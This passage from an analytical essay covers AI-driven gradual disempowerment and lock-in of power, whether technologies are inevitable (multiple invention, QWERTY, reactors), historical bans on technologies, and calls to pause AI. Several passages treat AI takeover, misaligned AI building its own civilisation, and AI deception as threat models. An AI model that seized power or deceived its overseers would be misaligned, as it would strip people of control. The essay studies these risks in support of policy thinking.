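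Something similar could happen to culture. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without human followers, this limit on harmful ideologies would disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make it difficult to notice the problem and stop it, for much the same reasons as Dafoe. Using one system to correct another could also backfire. If governments shared out the wealth after automation, as Mechanize expects, citizens who had once paid for the government would depend on it for their income, so they would have less power over it at a time when they needed more.

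In this account, an executive who refuses to automate has almost no influence, because a competitor will do it. Legislators, voters and governments able to make agreements with each other matter more, because they can change the incentives for everyone at once. This is nearly the opposite of the coup theory, in which stopping a handful of plotters could be enough. Spreading AI among many companies would make a coup harder but do little against gradual disempowerment, and might increase the competition that drives it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

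The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it doesn't show that only dependence on citizens keeps a government decent. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in large quantities in 1969, and it has remained one. This is a weak test because Norwegians still work and pay taxes, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they exist before it arrives.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario treats people as passive. All of its feedback loops make matters worse, and it leaves out the strikes, political movements and revolts that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked. He also thinks countries will diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese state controls companies more tightly. For disempowerment to be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and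 colleagues put it, all of them would have to fail to prevent it.

He is right that the scenario needs more politics, though his historical examples are not very encouraging. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, but mechanisation continued. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt but expect AI-equipped police to prevent it, which assumes that policing has already been automated. As long as employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, resistance has real force, so what people do early may matter much more than what they do later.

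### How far the past is a guide

History offers little evidence that institutions can be permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, the Aztec empire about 100 and the Tokugawa shogunate about 250. Some organisations last longer by changing what they stand for. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. MacAskill's best example of lasting values is the US Constitution, but Americans have amended it many times, including to abolish slavery.

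Attempts to destroy an alternative have sometimes had more lasting effects. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that regimes have fallen because of invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders, and that AGI could remove all four causes. The evidence on leaders' deaths is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Sandberg, who found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, a longer life would do little to protect the rule of a tyrant who still depended on human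 guards, and loyal AI forces would help him much more.

No one yet has the technology to lock in power. In December 2026 armies and police forces still consisted mainly of people, and alignment methods were unreliable. But MacAskill argues that lock-in could begin before all the tools exist. Rulers who were secure for 10 years could use that time to secure their power for the next 20, then the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

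This works only if the risk of failure falls at each step. Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, and each period is twice as long as the last. They have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, starting from 10%, they have about an 81% chance of never falling. Past rulers have not kept halving the risk, so the argument still depends on future technology, even if the first step does not.

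Critics of longtermism often accept that preventing extinction could have permanent effects, but expect the effects of most other actions to fade over time. MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than they assume. He thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth after humans died out, and gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of space if none evolved. On these estimates, the chance that human extinction would leave the region empty is less than a quarter. He also points out that misaligned AI would probably build its own civilisation after taking over. Anyone who calls that a long-term disaster is judging one kind of civilisation to be worse than another, and so can't consistently say that such judgements are hopeless.

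That argument is a good reply to people who make an exception only for extinction and AI takeover, but it does less to show that anyone can tell which actions will help. The first country to build superintelligence may shape everything afterwards, but it is harder to say which country would shape it better. MacAskill himself requires an effect to be predictable as well as lasting. Bostrom's early advice to speed up the development of superintelligence shows how quickly a recommendation can become disputed.

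*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* concludes that many of the proposed actions may achieve nothing but are still worthwhile on average if lasting path dependence is real. The case is stronger for actions that would also help people now. Preventing a coup, for example, spares people from living under the resulting regime, however long it would have lasted. Accepting one group's dominance now for the sake of better values in the distant future has no such benefit if the prediction is wrong.

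## Would the same technologies have come in any case?

Barnett and colleagues think the order of inventions is largely fixed, while Acemoglu and Johnson think societies have a wide choice. Nobody can rerun the nineteenth century to find out who is right, but history offers partial substitutes for that experiment. Inventors have often solved the same problem without knowing of each other. Societies on different continents developed separately for thousands of years. Changes in fuel prices and population also let us test whether money can draw researchers from one field to another.

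### Inventing the same thing twice

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. Kevin Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, puts Gray three hours ahead, while Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, puts Bell ahead by a few hours. The order hardly matters to whether telephones would have existed, since by Kelly's account at least three other people had already built working models.

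In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, worked out how to make aluminium cheaply. Each dissolved aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passed an electric current through it. In the 1930s Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both developed jet engines.

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of multiple discovery in 1922 and asked whether inventions were inevitable. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had collected 261 by 1961. He argued that multiple discovery is normal and that discoveries made only once are what need explaining. He thought most of those would have been made again if news of the first discovery had not stopped everyone else. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton pointed to scientists' concern with being first, which would make little sense if they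 expected no rivals. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1949 described dropping a set of questions once he saw other authors pursuing them.

Merton was right that the lists miss duplicates that people abandoned. But the compilers were looking for duplicates, so they had no reason to record inventions that only one person made. A list of 148 cases shows that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. Merton's argument also makes it hard to say what would count as a unique discovery, because any discovery made by one person can be described as an interrupted multiple.

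The inventors on the lists also started with most of the same knowledge and equipment. Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry, and dynamos had recently made large electric currents cheap enough for their process to be profitable. Their simultaneous discovery is good evidence that someone would soon have found the method given the science and equipment of 1886, but much weaker evidence that the same science would have existed by then if the eighteenth century had gone differently.

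The jet engine is not a clean case of independent invention. Frank Whittle applied for a patent in Britain in 1930, and because the Air Ministry saw no need for secrecy, it was published and could be read in Germany. He let it lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee. Whittle and Hans von Ohain, in Germany, both had engines running in 1937, but Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939 and Britain only in 1941. Both countries were capable of developing the idea, and when they did so depended largely on whether backers were willing to pay for it.

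### How often it happens

More recent work has tried to count what share of all discoveries were made independently more than once. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*, and Potter made his own count using about 190 major inventions from Wikipedia's timeline.

| Sample | Period | Share with an independent duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 academic scientists | 1966 | about 2.5% |
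| Protein structures | 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patent applications, judged by disputes over who invented first | 1998–2014 | 0.02% |
| Major inventions with more than one success or near-success | 1800–1970 | 38% |
| Major inventions with any other serious attempt or workable description | 1800–1970 | 55% |

The patent figure greatly understates redundancy, because most people who discover that someone has beaten them never file an application or start a dispute. Potter's 55% is too high, because it counts cases like that of the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who in 1926 patented a kind of transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. Potter's 38% is the better guide for major inventions, though he admits that many of his classifications were judgement calls.

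Even so, the gap between 3% and 38% is probably real, because important problems attract more people. In structural biology, where researchers register their results before publication, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy shows how such differences add up over 20 years. If the chance that someone else will publish a given idea is 2.5% a year, there is a 60% chance that nobody will have published it by the end of that period. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody will have published it falls to 12%.

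Clancy concludes that the main ideas in human knowledge would probably have come anyway, but the more minor ones might not have. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are working on them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions of that kind and still has a high rate of duplication. But a list of historic inventions can't include important ideas that nobody had, so it tends to make progress look more secure than it is.

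Wars have separated scientists who once read each other's work. After the First World War began, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied in depth. Even good researchers with the same training can neglect a valuable area for decades.

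Nuclear physics shows the opposite pattern. Kelly describes how six isolated teams, three of them in the United States, each found the formula that predicts whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. All six started from the discovery of fission, which German chemists published in early 1939. Four treated the formula as mere theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built a bomb. Physicists were very likely to find the formula, but finding it did not determine who would have the weapon.

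Another approach is to ask how long inventions waited after they became possible. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Potter has since used the AI model Claude to check a wide range of inventions and found that most could not have come much earlier. For example, engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which made powered flight feasible from the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

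A delay of 15 years is a long time in politics, even if it is short in the history of flight. If someone had flown in 1888, armies would have had 26 years instead of 11 to develop military aircraft before the First World War. Some delays are much longer. According to an essay in Asterisk about a timeline of more than 1,550 technologies, glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. People already had water clocks, so perhaps nobody felt they needed an hourglass. It is also easier to find a missing prerequisite after the fact than to prove that nothing was missing, so inventions may seem to have come sooner after they became possible than they did.

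### Continents apart

Societies with no contact are a better test than rival inventors, who drew on the same science. Kelly used the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric inventions that appeared separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. He found that they appeared in nearly the same order in all three regions, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Including the Americas, which had 22 of the inventions, lowered the correlation to 0.85.

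The case is weaker than these figures suggest. Troeng's list contains only inventions that all three regions made, so it leaves out anything that one of them missed. Part of the order was unavoidable, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. The first Americans also brought fire and stone tools from Asia, so they did not have to reinvent them.

Later inventions are better evidence. People began farming independently in about six places and invented writing in three or four. Hunters in both South America and South-East Asia made blowguns, padded the darts to fit the tube, poisoned the tips and carried them in a quill to avoid pricking themselves.

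The differences were large too. No society in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived, some 2,700 years after iron became common in the Near East. The Incas governed roughly 10 million people using records kept on knotted cords instead of in writing. Durable rubber, however, came first in the Americas. People in Mesoamerica were making it by about 1600 BC, using latex mixed with the juice of a vine. Europeans had no rubber trees, and nobody in Europe or the United States could make rubber that stayed firm in summer and flexible in winter until about 1840.

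Technologies can therefore appear in the same order in two places, but thousands of years apart. Those gaps did much to determine what happened when the two worlds met, for the reasons Dafoe gives about military competition.

### Keyboards and reactors

Kelly accepts that the details of an invention are not fixed in advance. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, shapes and bases. Kelly also separates two meanings of "inevitable" on his website, The Technium. He thinks someone will eventually build a prototype of almost anything, including a jetpack, but very few inventions go on to dominate their field, and path dependence concerns which ones do.

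The economist Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners settled on the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, perhaps to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned the layout they would find in offices, and offices bought the machines that typists could use. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy tests in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, yet hardly anyone switched.

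In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that this evidence was poor. Dvorak was a Navy expert on such matters during the war and may have run the tests himself. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists who trained on his keyboard for four hours a day needed more than 25 days just to regain their old speed. Other studies put the keyboard's advantage at a few per cent.

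A small advantage can still go unused. Suppose retraining on a new keyboard layout takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster. The typist recovers the lost time after about 2,000 hours of typing, or two years at four hours per working day. That is worthwhile for someone who will type for 20 years, but not for an employer whose typists leave after 18 months. The keyboard example shows that a standard can outlive its original purpose, but not that the world lost much by keeping it.

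Nuclear reactors are a more important case. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) described how light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, beat designs that used heavy water or gas. Admiral Hyman Rickover chose light water for the US Navy's submarines, which needed a compact engine more than a cheap one. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, engineers adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier, and the plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them, but buyers took the low prices as a sign that the technology was cheap. Each new plant then gave the industry experience with light water that it lacked with the rival designs, and in 1969 even France gave up its own gas-cooled design. More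 than four-fifths of the reactors now in operation are light-water reactors.

Cowan thought another design might have turned out better with the same investment. Nobody can test that, and the rival designs have a mixed record. Canada has run heavy-water reactors for decades, but Britain began a gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965 that produced no electricity until 1983. The history does show that one military customer with unusual needs can settle a design for everyone.

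The choice of reactor design also affected much more than the price of electricity. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, so a country that builds them needs no enrichment plant, but they are also well suited to making plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied. If heavy water had become the world standard, governments would have faced a different problem in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

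In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy draws on such research to argue that path dependence is strong but limited. Most technologies combine earlier ones, and the number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone can explore. For example, 100 components make 4,950 pairs and almost 4 million sets of four. Researchers try a small, somewhat haphazard selection, and the options that get an early lead attract more work. Path dependence is limited because only a few combinations may be useful, people can reach the same laws of nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. Clancy expects the major kinds of technology to appear eventually in any rerun of history, but thinks policy can strongly influence their timing, order and details.

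### When prices and markets change

The theory of directed technical change predicts that inventors will follow profit. Economists have tested this by finding changes in profit that the inventors did not cause.

David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) counted US patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies, including solar power and the recovery of waste heat. A 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised these technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. At that rate, a doubling of energy prices would raise their share by about 27%. Inventors also responded to how much useful earlier work they could build on. The effect of prices is hard to isolate because they moved mostly with the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments were also spending more on energy research and changing their regulations.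 Popp allowed for the public spending, but this doesn't fully solve the problem.

Cars allow a sharper comparison, because fuel taxes differ between countries. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) used firms' earlier patents to estimate which national markets each firm depended on, and so which fuel prices it faced. Firms facing a 10% higher fuel price filed about 10% more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and fewer for combustion engines. Firms with a long history in combustion engines tended to stay with them. In a simulation with fuel prices 40% above their 2005 level, the stock of clean inventions overtook the stock of dirty ones in about 15 years.

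Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm can file many for a car it never sells. Makers of phones and laptops also did much of the early work on the batteries that later made electric cars practical, and they had no reason to care about the price of petrol.

*Market Size in Innovation* (Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, 2004) used the ageing of the US population to estimate how market size affects the development of new drugs. As the baby boomers aged, the market grew first for drugs used by young adults and later for drugs used by the middle-aged, and drug companies had no influence over when these people were born. A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs, a surprisingly large effect. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Pierre Dubois and colleagues, 2015) used sales data from several countries and put the figure at about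 0.23%.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, and both depend on the state of the science. The market for an Alzheimer's treatment grew steadily as populations aged, but US regulators approved no new kind of drug for the disease between 2003 and 2021. Companies spent heavily, but nearly all the drugs they tested failed.

These studies are evidence against Smith's doubt that anyone can steer invention, at least through broad changes in prices and demand, the kind of policy he already prefers. They measure how many inventors move from one existing field to another, and how soon. None of them shows a government bringing about an entirely new kind of technology.

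### Predicting the arrival of AI

If technology followed a fixed course, people who knew its past should be able to predict its future fairly well. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines how such predictions have turned out. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. In the United States, internet use has since passed 90%.

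Both men had trouble with the same piece of mathematics. Growth that meets a limit follows an S-shaped curve, and its growth rate at any moment is

*r*(1 − *x*/*K*),

where *r* is the initial rate, *x* the present level and *K* the limit. When *x* is a twentieth of *K*, the rate is still 95% of what it was at the start, so noisy data will look just like growth without a limit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s, accepts that each technology levels off but thinks a new one always takes over. Past data cannot settle whether that will continue.

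Fisher and Severini chose these examples to illustrate an argument and did not score a complete set of forecasts. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls another failed forecast, a February 2001 magazine cover announcing that someone would clone a human within 12 months. Such failures show that confident forecasts can be badly wrong about dates, but they don't rule out the technology arriving later.

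Fisher and Severini also argue that believing a technology is inevitable helps bring it about. If companies and governments think human-level AI is certain to come, they will race to have it first. That is plausible, though believing that a rival might succeed is enough to start a race.

The argument about computing power is more precise than these long extrapolations. Barnett and colleagues, and more cautiously Dafoe, argue that large language models came when computing became cheap enough to train them. The speed of imitation gives this some support. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within about a year Google and Anthropic had models of similar ability. But those companies had seen that the approach worked, so unlike Hall and Héroult, they were not independent inventors.

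The date at which computing becomes cheap enough for a technology also depends on the budget. Suppose GPT-4's training cost $100 million in 2022, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which is close to what the research group Epoch AI has estimated for these chips. The same training would have cost about $1.6 billion in 2012, less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, so a government could have afforded it. But nobody knew what to build, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017.

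The price of computing probably depended in part on demand for video games. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for games, and the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, convincing many researchers that the method worked, ran on two gaming cards. If drug research follows the size of the market, chip research probably does too, and with fewer gamers, computing cheap enough for AI might have come years later. Companies also had some choice over when to release their products. Google had a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not make a chatbot based on it generally available until 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become popular.

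Cheap computing therefore makes it likely that someone would have built large language models within several years. It does not explain why they reached the public as chatbots or who controlled them.

### Whether, when, in what form and with what effects

The evidence bears unevenly on the four things that can be open or fixed about a technology.

| Evidence | Whether it comes | When | In what form | With what effects |
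|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous invention | Likely for important ideas, given the same science | Usually within years or decades | Details vary | Little evidence |
| Isolated societies | Likely for many basic technologies | Can differ by thousands of years | Depends partly on local materials | Little evidence |
| Keyboards and reactors | Not tested | Not tested | Early choices can last | Some, through the choice of reactor |
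| Patent and drug studies | Not tested for whole new fields | Money can bring inventions forward | Money can shift research between rival designs | Not measured |
| Computing power and AI | Likely once computing was cheap | Within several years | Largely open | No evidence |

The determinists' case is strongest on whether a major technology arrives, and it weakens from left to right across the table. Almost all of this evidence comes from technologies that people were free to develop, so it cannot show what happens when a society tries to stop one.

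## Can societies refuse or delay a technology that pays?

People have sometimes held back a technology even though someone stood to gain a great deal from it. AI Impacts, a small research organisation, collects such cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* to see how societies handle powerful new technologies. Sandberg's similar survey of bans includes many that failed. The table compares nine cases. The dollar figures are rough estimates by AI Impacts, and the other entries in that column only indicate how much was at stake.

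| Technology | Value forgone | Who held it back | By what means | How long it held | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Great military power | Nuclear states and most others | Treaty, inspections, control of materials, political pressure | Since 1968, but nine states have them | A nuclear ally's protection, for some |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain military value | Most states | Treaty without inspections, strong taboo | Since 1972, but the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
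| Nuclear power | Billions to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Voters and governments in some countries | Referendums, bans, costly safety rules | Italy since 1987, Germany since 2011 | Coal, gas, later wind and solar |
| Human cloning | Little | Most governments | National bans | Since the late 1990s | Fertility treatment, for most purposes |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and campaigners | Opposition to experiments | Since 1974, weaker since 2006 | Cutting emissions, which is slower |
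| Human challenge trials for covid vaccines | Billions to trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives | Ethics boards and drug companies | Medical norms, refusal of approval | About a year | Ordinary trials, which are slower |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Treaty members | Ban before first use | Since 1995 | Dazzling lasers, other weapons |
| Genetically modified crops | No agreed figure | The European Union and others | Slow approvals, national bans | Since the late 1990s, with exceptions | Conventional crops, imported feed |
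| Strong encryption | Security for online trade | US government | Export controls, a chip with a government key | Until about 2000 | None as secure |

The most serious breach was the Soviet biological weapons programme. After signing the 1972 treaty, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its research, employing tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that officially did civilian work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, and it still has no enforcement comparable to that for chemical weapons.

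### Three expensive refusals

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's detailed studies of three of the cases. Geoengineering involves the largest sums. Spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion. For decades, climate scientists mostly avoided the subject. After a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, but opponents continued to obstruct outdoor experiments. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden after Saami leaders objected, although the balloon would not have released any particles. Opponents say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but its safety is hard to show without experiments.

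Nuclear power was already in use when opposition grew. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper as more were built, as solar panels did later. Then public opposition and stricter rules reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. Refusal varied by country, with Italy closing its reactors while France built dozens.

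In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards have good reason to be cautious, because people will blame them if a volunteer dies but will hardly thank them if a vaccine arrives early.

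AI Impacts is mainly unsure whether anyone could have collected the money in these cases. Nuclear power makes the air cleaner, but utilities cannot charge for that. An earlier vaccine would have saved lives but might not have earned its maker much more, because demand was not changing quickly. AI Impacts therefore cannot tell whether the financial temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

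The doubt is weaker for geoengineering. Even with the lowest estimated benefit and the highest estimated cost, a country that received just over 1% of the benefit would gain by paying for the whole programme itself. Several countries are large enough to receive that share, but none has tried such a programme. Their governments may fear that neighbours would blame them for any drought that followed. Warming has also done much less damage so far than the mid-century estimates are based on, so countries have lost fairly little by waiting.

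### What makes a ban work

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when the decision is made and enforced at a single point. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to have it are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers have a say.

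Low demand explains some of the successes. Few people wanted to clone themselves, and armies showed little interest in blinding lasers, though the Red Cross still welcomed the treaty banning them as the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon before its use in battle. Some governments badly want nuclear weapons, but a bomb requires rare materials and specialised plants, which other countries can watch and restrict. A single point of enforcement can also be effective, as it was with online gambling. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined gamblers found ways round this, but it prevented a large American market from growing.

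The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but the controls failed because programs are easy to copy and online businesses badly needed encryption. Supporters of one program, PGP, printed its source code in books, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

Sandberg adds that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers need funding and companies dislike lawsuits. A ban can leave the technology to the people who care least about the rules. Drug prohibition, for example, stopped most scientific work on the banned drugs for decades, while smugglers and illegal producers kept innovating.

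None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. This matters most for the technologies Bostrom fears, because a single evasion could be fatal.

### The claim about substitutes

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can forgo a technology only if it has a good substitute or its advantage is slow to come. They give nuclear power and cloning as examples. Genetically modified crops also fit this claim, since European farmers could sow conventional seed instead. Encryption fits too, because nothing else protected credit card numbers as well, and the restrictions on it collapsed. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's attempt to stop exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which failed because people smuggled the designs abroad.

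Geoengineering and challenge trials do not fit Barnett and colleagues' claim. Reflecting sunlight could cool the planet within months or years, whereas cutting emissions takes decades. An ordinary trial can replace a challenge trial only if a month's delay does not matter, and during the pandemic it mattered a great deal. Barnett and colleagues could reply that most of these benefits go to the public, so nobody loses to a competitor by holding back. That is reasonable, but it narrows their claim to saying that restraint fails when a technology quickly gives its owner a competitive advantage that nothing else can provide.

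Even the narrower claim only partly fits nuclear weapons. Nobody prevented their arrival, but only nine countries have them, and many more could have built them. Japan and South Korea have relied on American protection, which is a partial substitute. South Africa had no such protector, but by 1991 it had dismantled the six bombs it had built, as the threats it faced receded. A substitute makes restraint easier but does not guarantee it. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons as a substitute, which counts against the other half of the claim.

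We cannot tell from these cases how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted, Barnett and colleagues emphasised failures, and both drew mainly on famous examples. Hardly anyone records a weapon that an engineer decided not to propose, or a minor ban that everyone soon ignored. AI Impacts' list also contains possible cases it has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some of these may be technologies that did not pay.

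### Does competition between states speed adoption?

If competition forces technology on societies, as Dafoe argues, countries should adopt it faster when they have more to fear from each other. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this with data on 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each year they measured how concentrated the world's population, military strength and heavy industry were in a few states, expecting more competition when power was spread more evenly.

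When power among states was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, the use of a new technology per person grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, fast enough to double in about 12 years rather than 16. Changes in the balance of power helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. The effect of concentration on adoption was about a fifth larger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

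The main example is Sweden, where parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways. Parliament agreed to large public investments soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. A leading supporter compared railways to fortifications, much as the Japanese reformers after Perry's visit treated modern industry as a matter of defence.

This is good evidence that competition speeds adoption, though the balance of power changes slowly and there were only a handful of large swings in two centuries. An effect of about a third also leaves room for domestic politics to matter a lot. The study covers technologies that most countries eventually wanted, so it does not show that competition would overcome a determined ban. It also found no link between the balance of power and the pace of invention.

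Milner and Solstad also note that dominant states find it easier to act together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. An agreement on AI may therefore be easier to reach while two countries lead than after several others have caught up.

### How AI compares

AI meets one of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban fairly well, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, in data centres too large to hide. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. However, a company that loses one site can look for another.

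Demand is the greatest obstacle to refusing or delaying AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A trained model is also a file that anyone can copy once it is published or stolen, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

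Limits on chips also become less effective as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which is close to what Epoch AI has estimated for language models. A system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. A ban on large training runs would therefore delay such systems, but a much longer delay would also require restrictions on research.

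By the standard of Barnett and colleagues, AI is among the hardest technologies to restrain, and nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. If controls on superintelligence worked as well as controls on nuclear weapons have, about nine states would have it. Keeping the number that low would be a considerable achievement if the danger grew with the number of systems, but it would be useless if one system were enough to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

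### AI projects that people abandoned

Organisations do drop particular AI systems. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined 91 such cases from a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or surveillance contributed to 81 of the decisions. But 85% of the systems were already in use when they were dropped, so in most cases the organisation had either not foreseen the problem or gone ahead anyway.

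The survey results differ. Respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have ended but did not. Development problems, such as poor data, played a part in 14 of these 17 cases, and ethical concerns in only three. The sample is very small, and a database of incidents naturally contains more scandals than routine technical failures.

Abandoned systems often came back in some form. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which makes software for screening job applicants, removed its facial analysis and kept the rest. Some organisations in the survey stopped building a tool because it was cheaper or easier to get one from outside. Decisions like these can spare people a bad product but do little to slow the technology.

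### Calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July. Around the same time, Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began organising the group that became PauseAI, which now has chapters in 15 countries.

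In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw little sense in slowing down AI development because, as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports, he thought the models of the time were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now had real failures to study. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, since by the time researchers had this evidence, companies and investors had far more to lose from a delay.

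The most detailed plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States, China and other major powers. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario, which is not a forecast, has America making only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that it was worth recommending even to people who would probably not listen.

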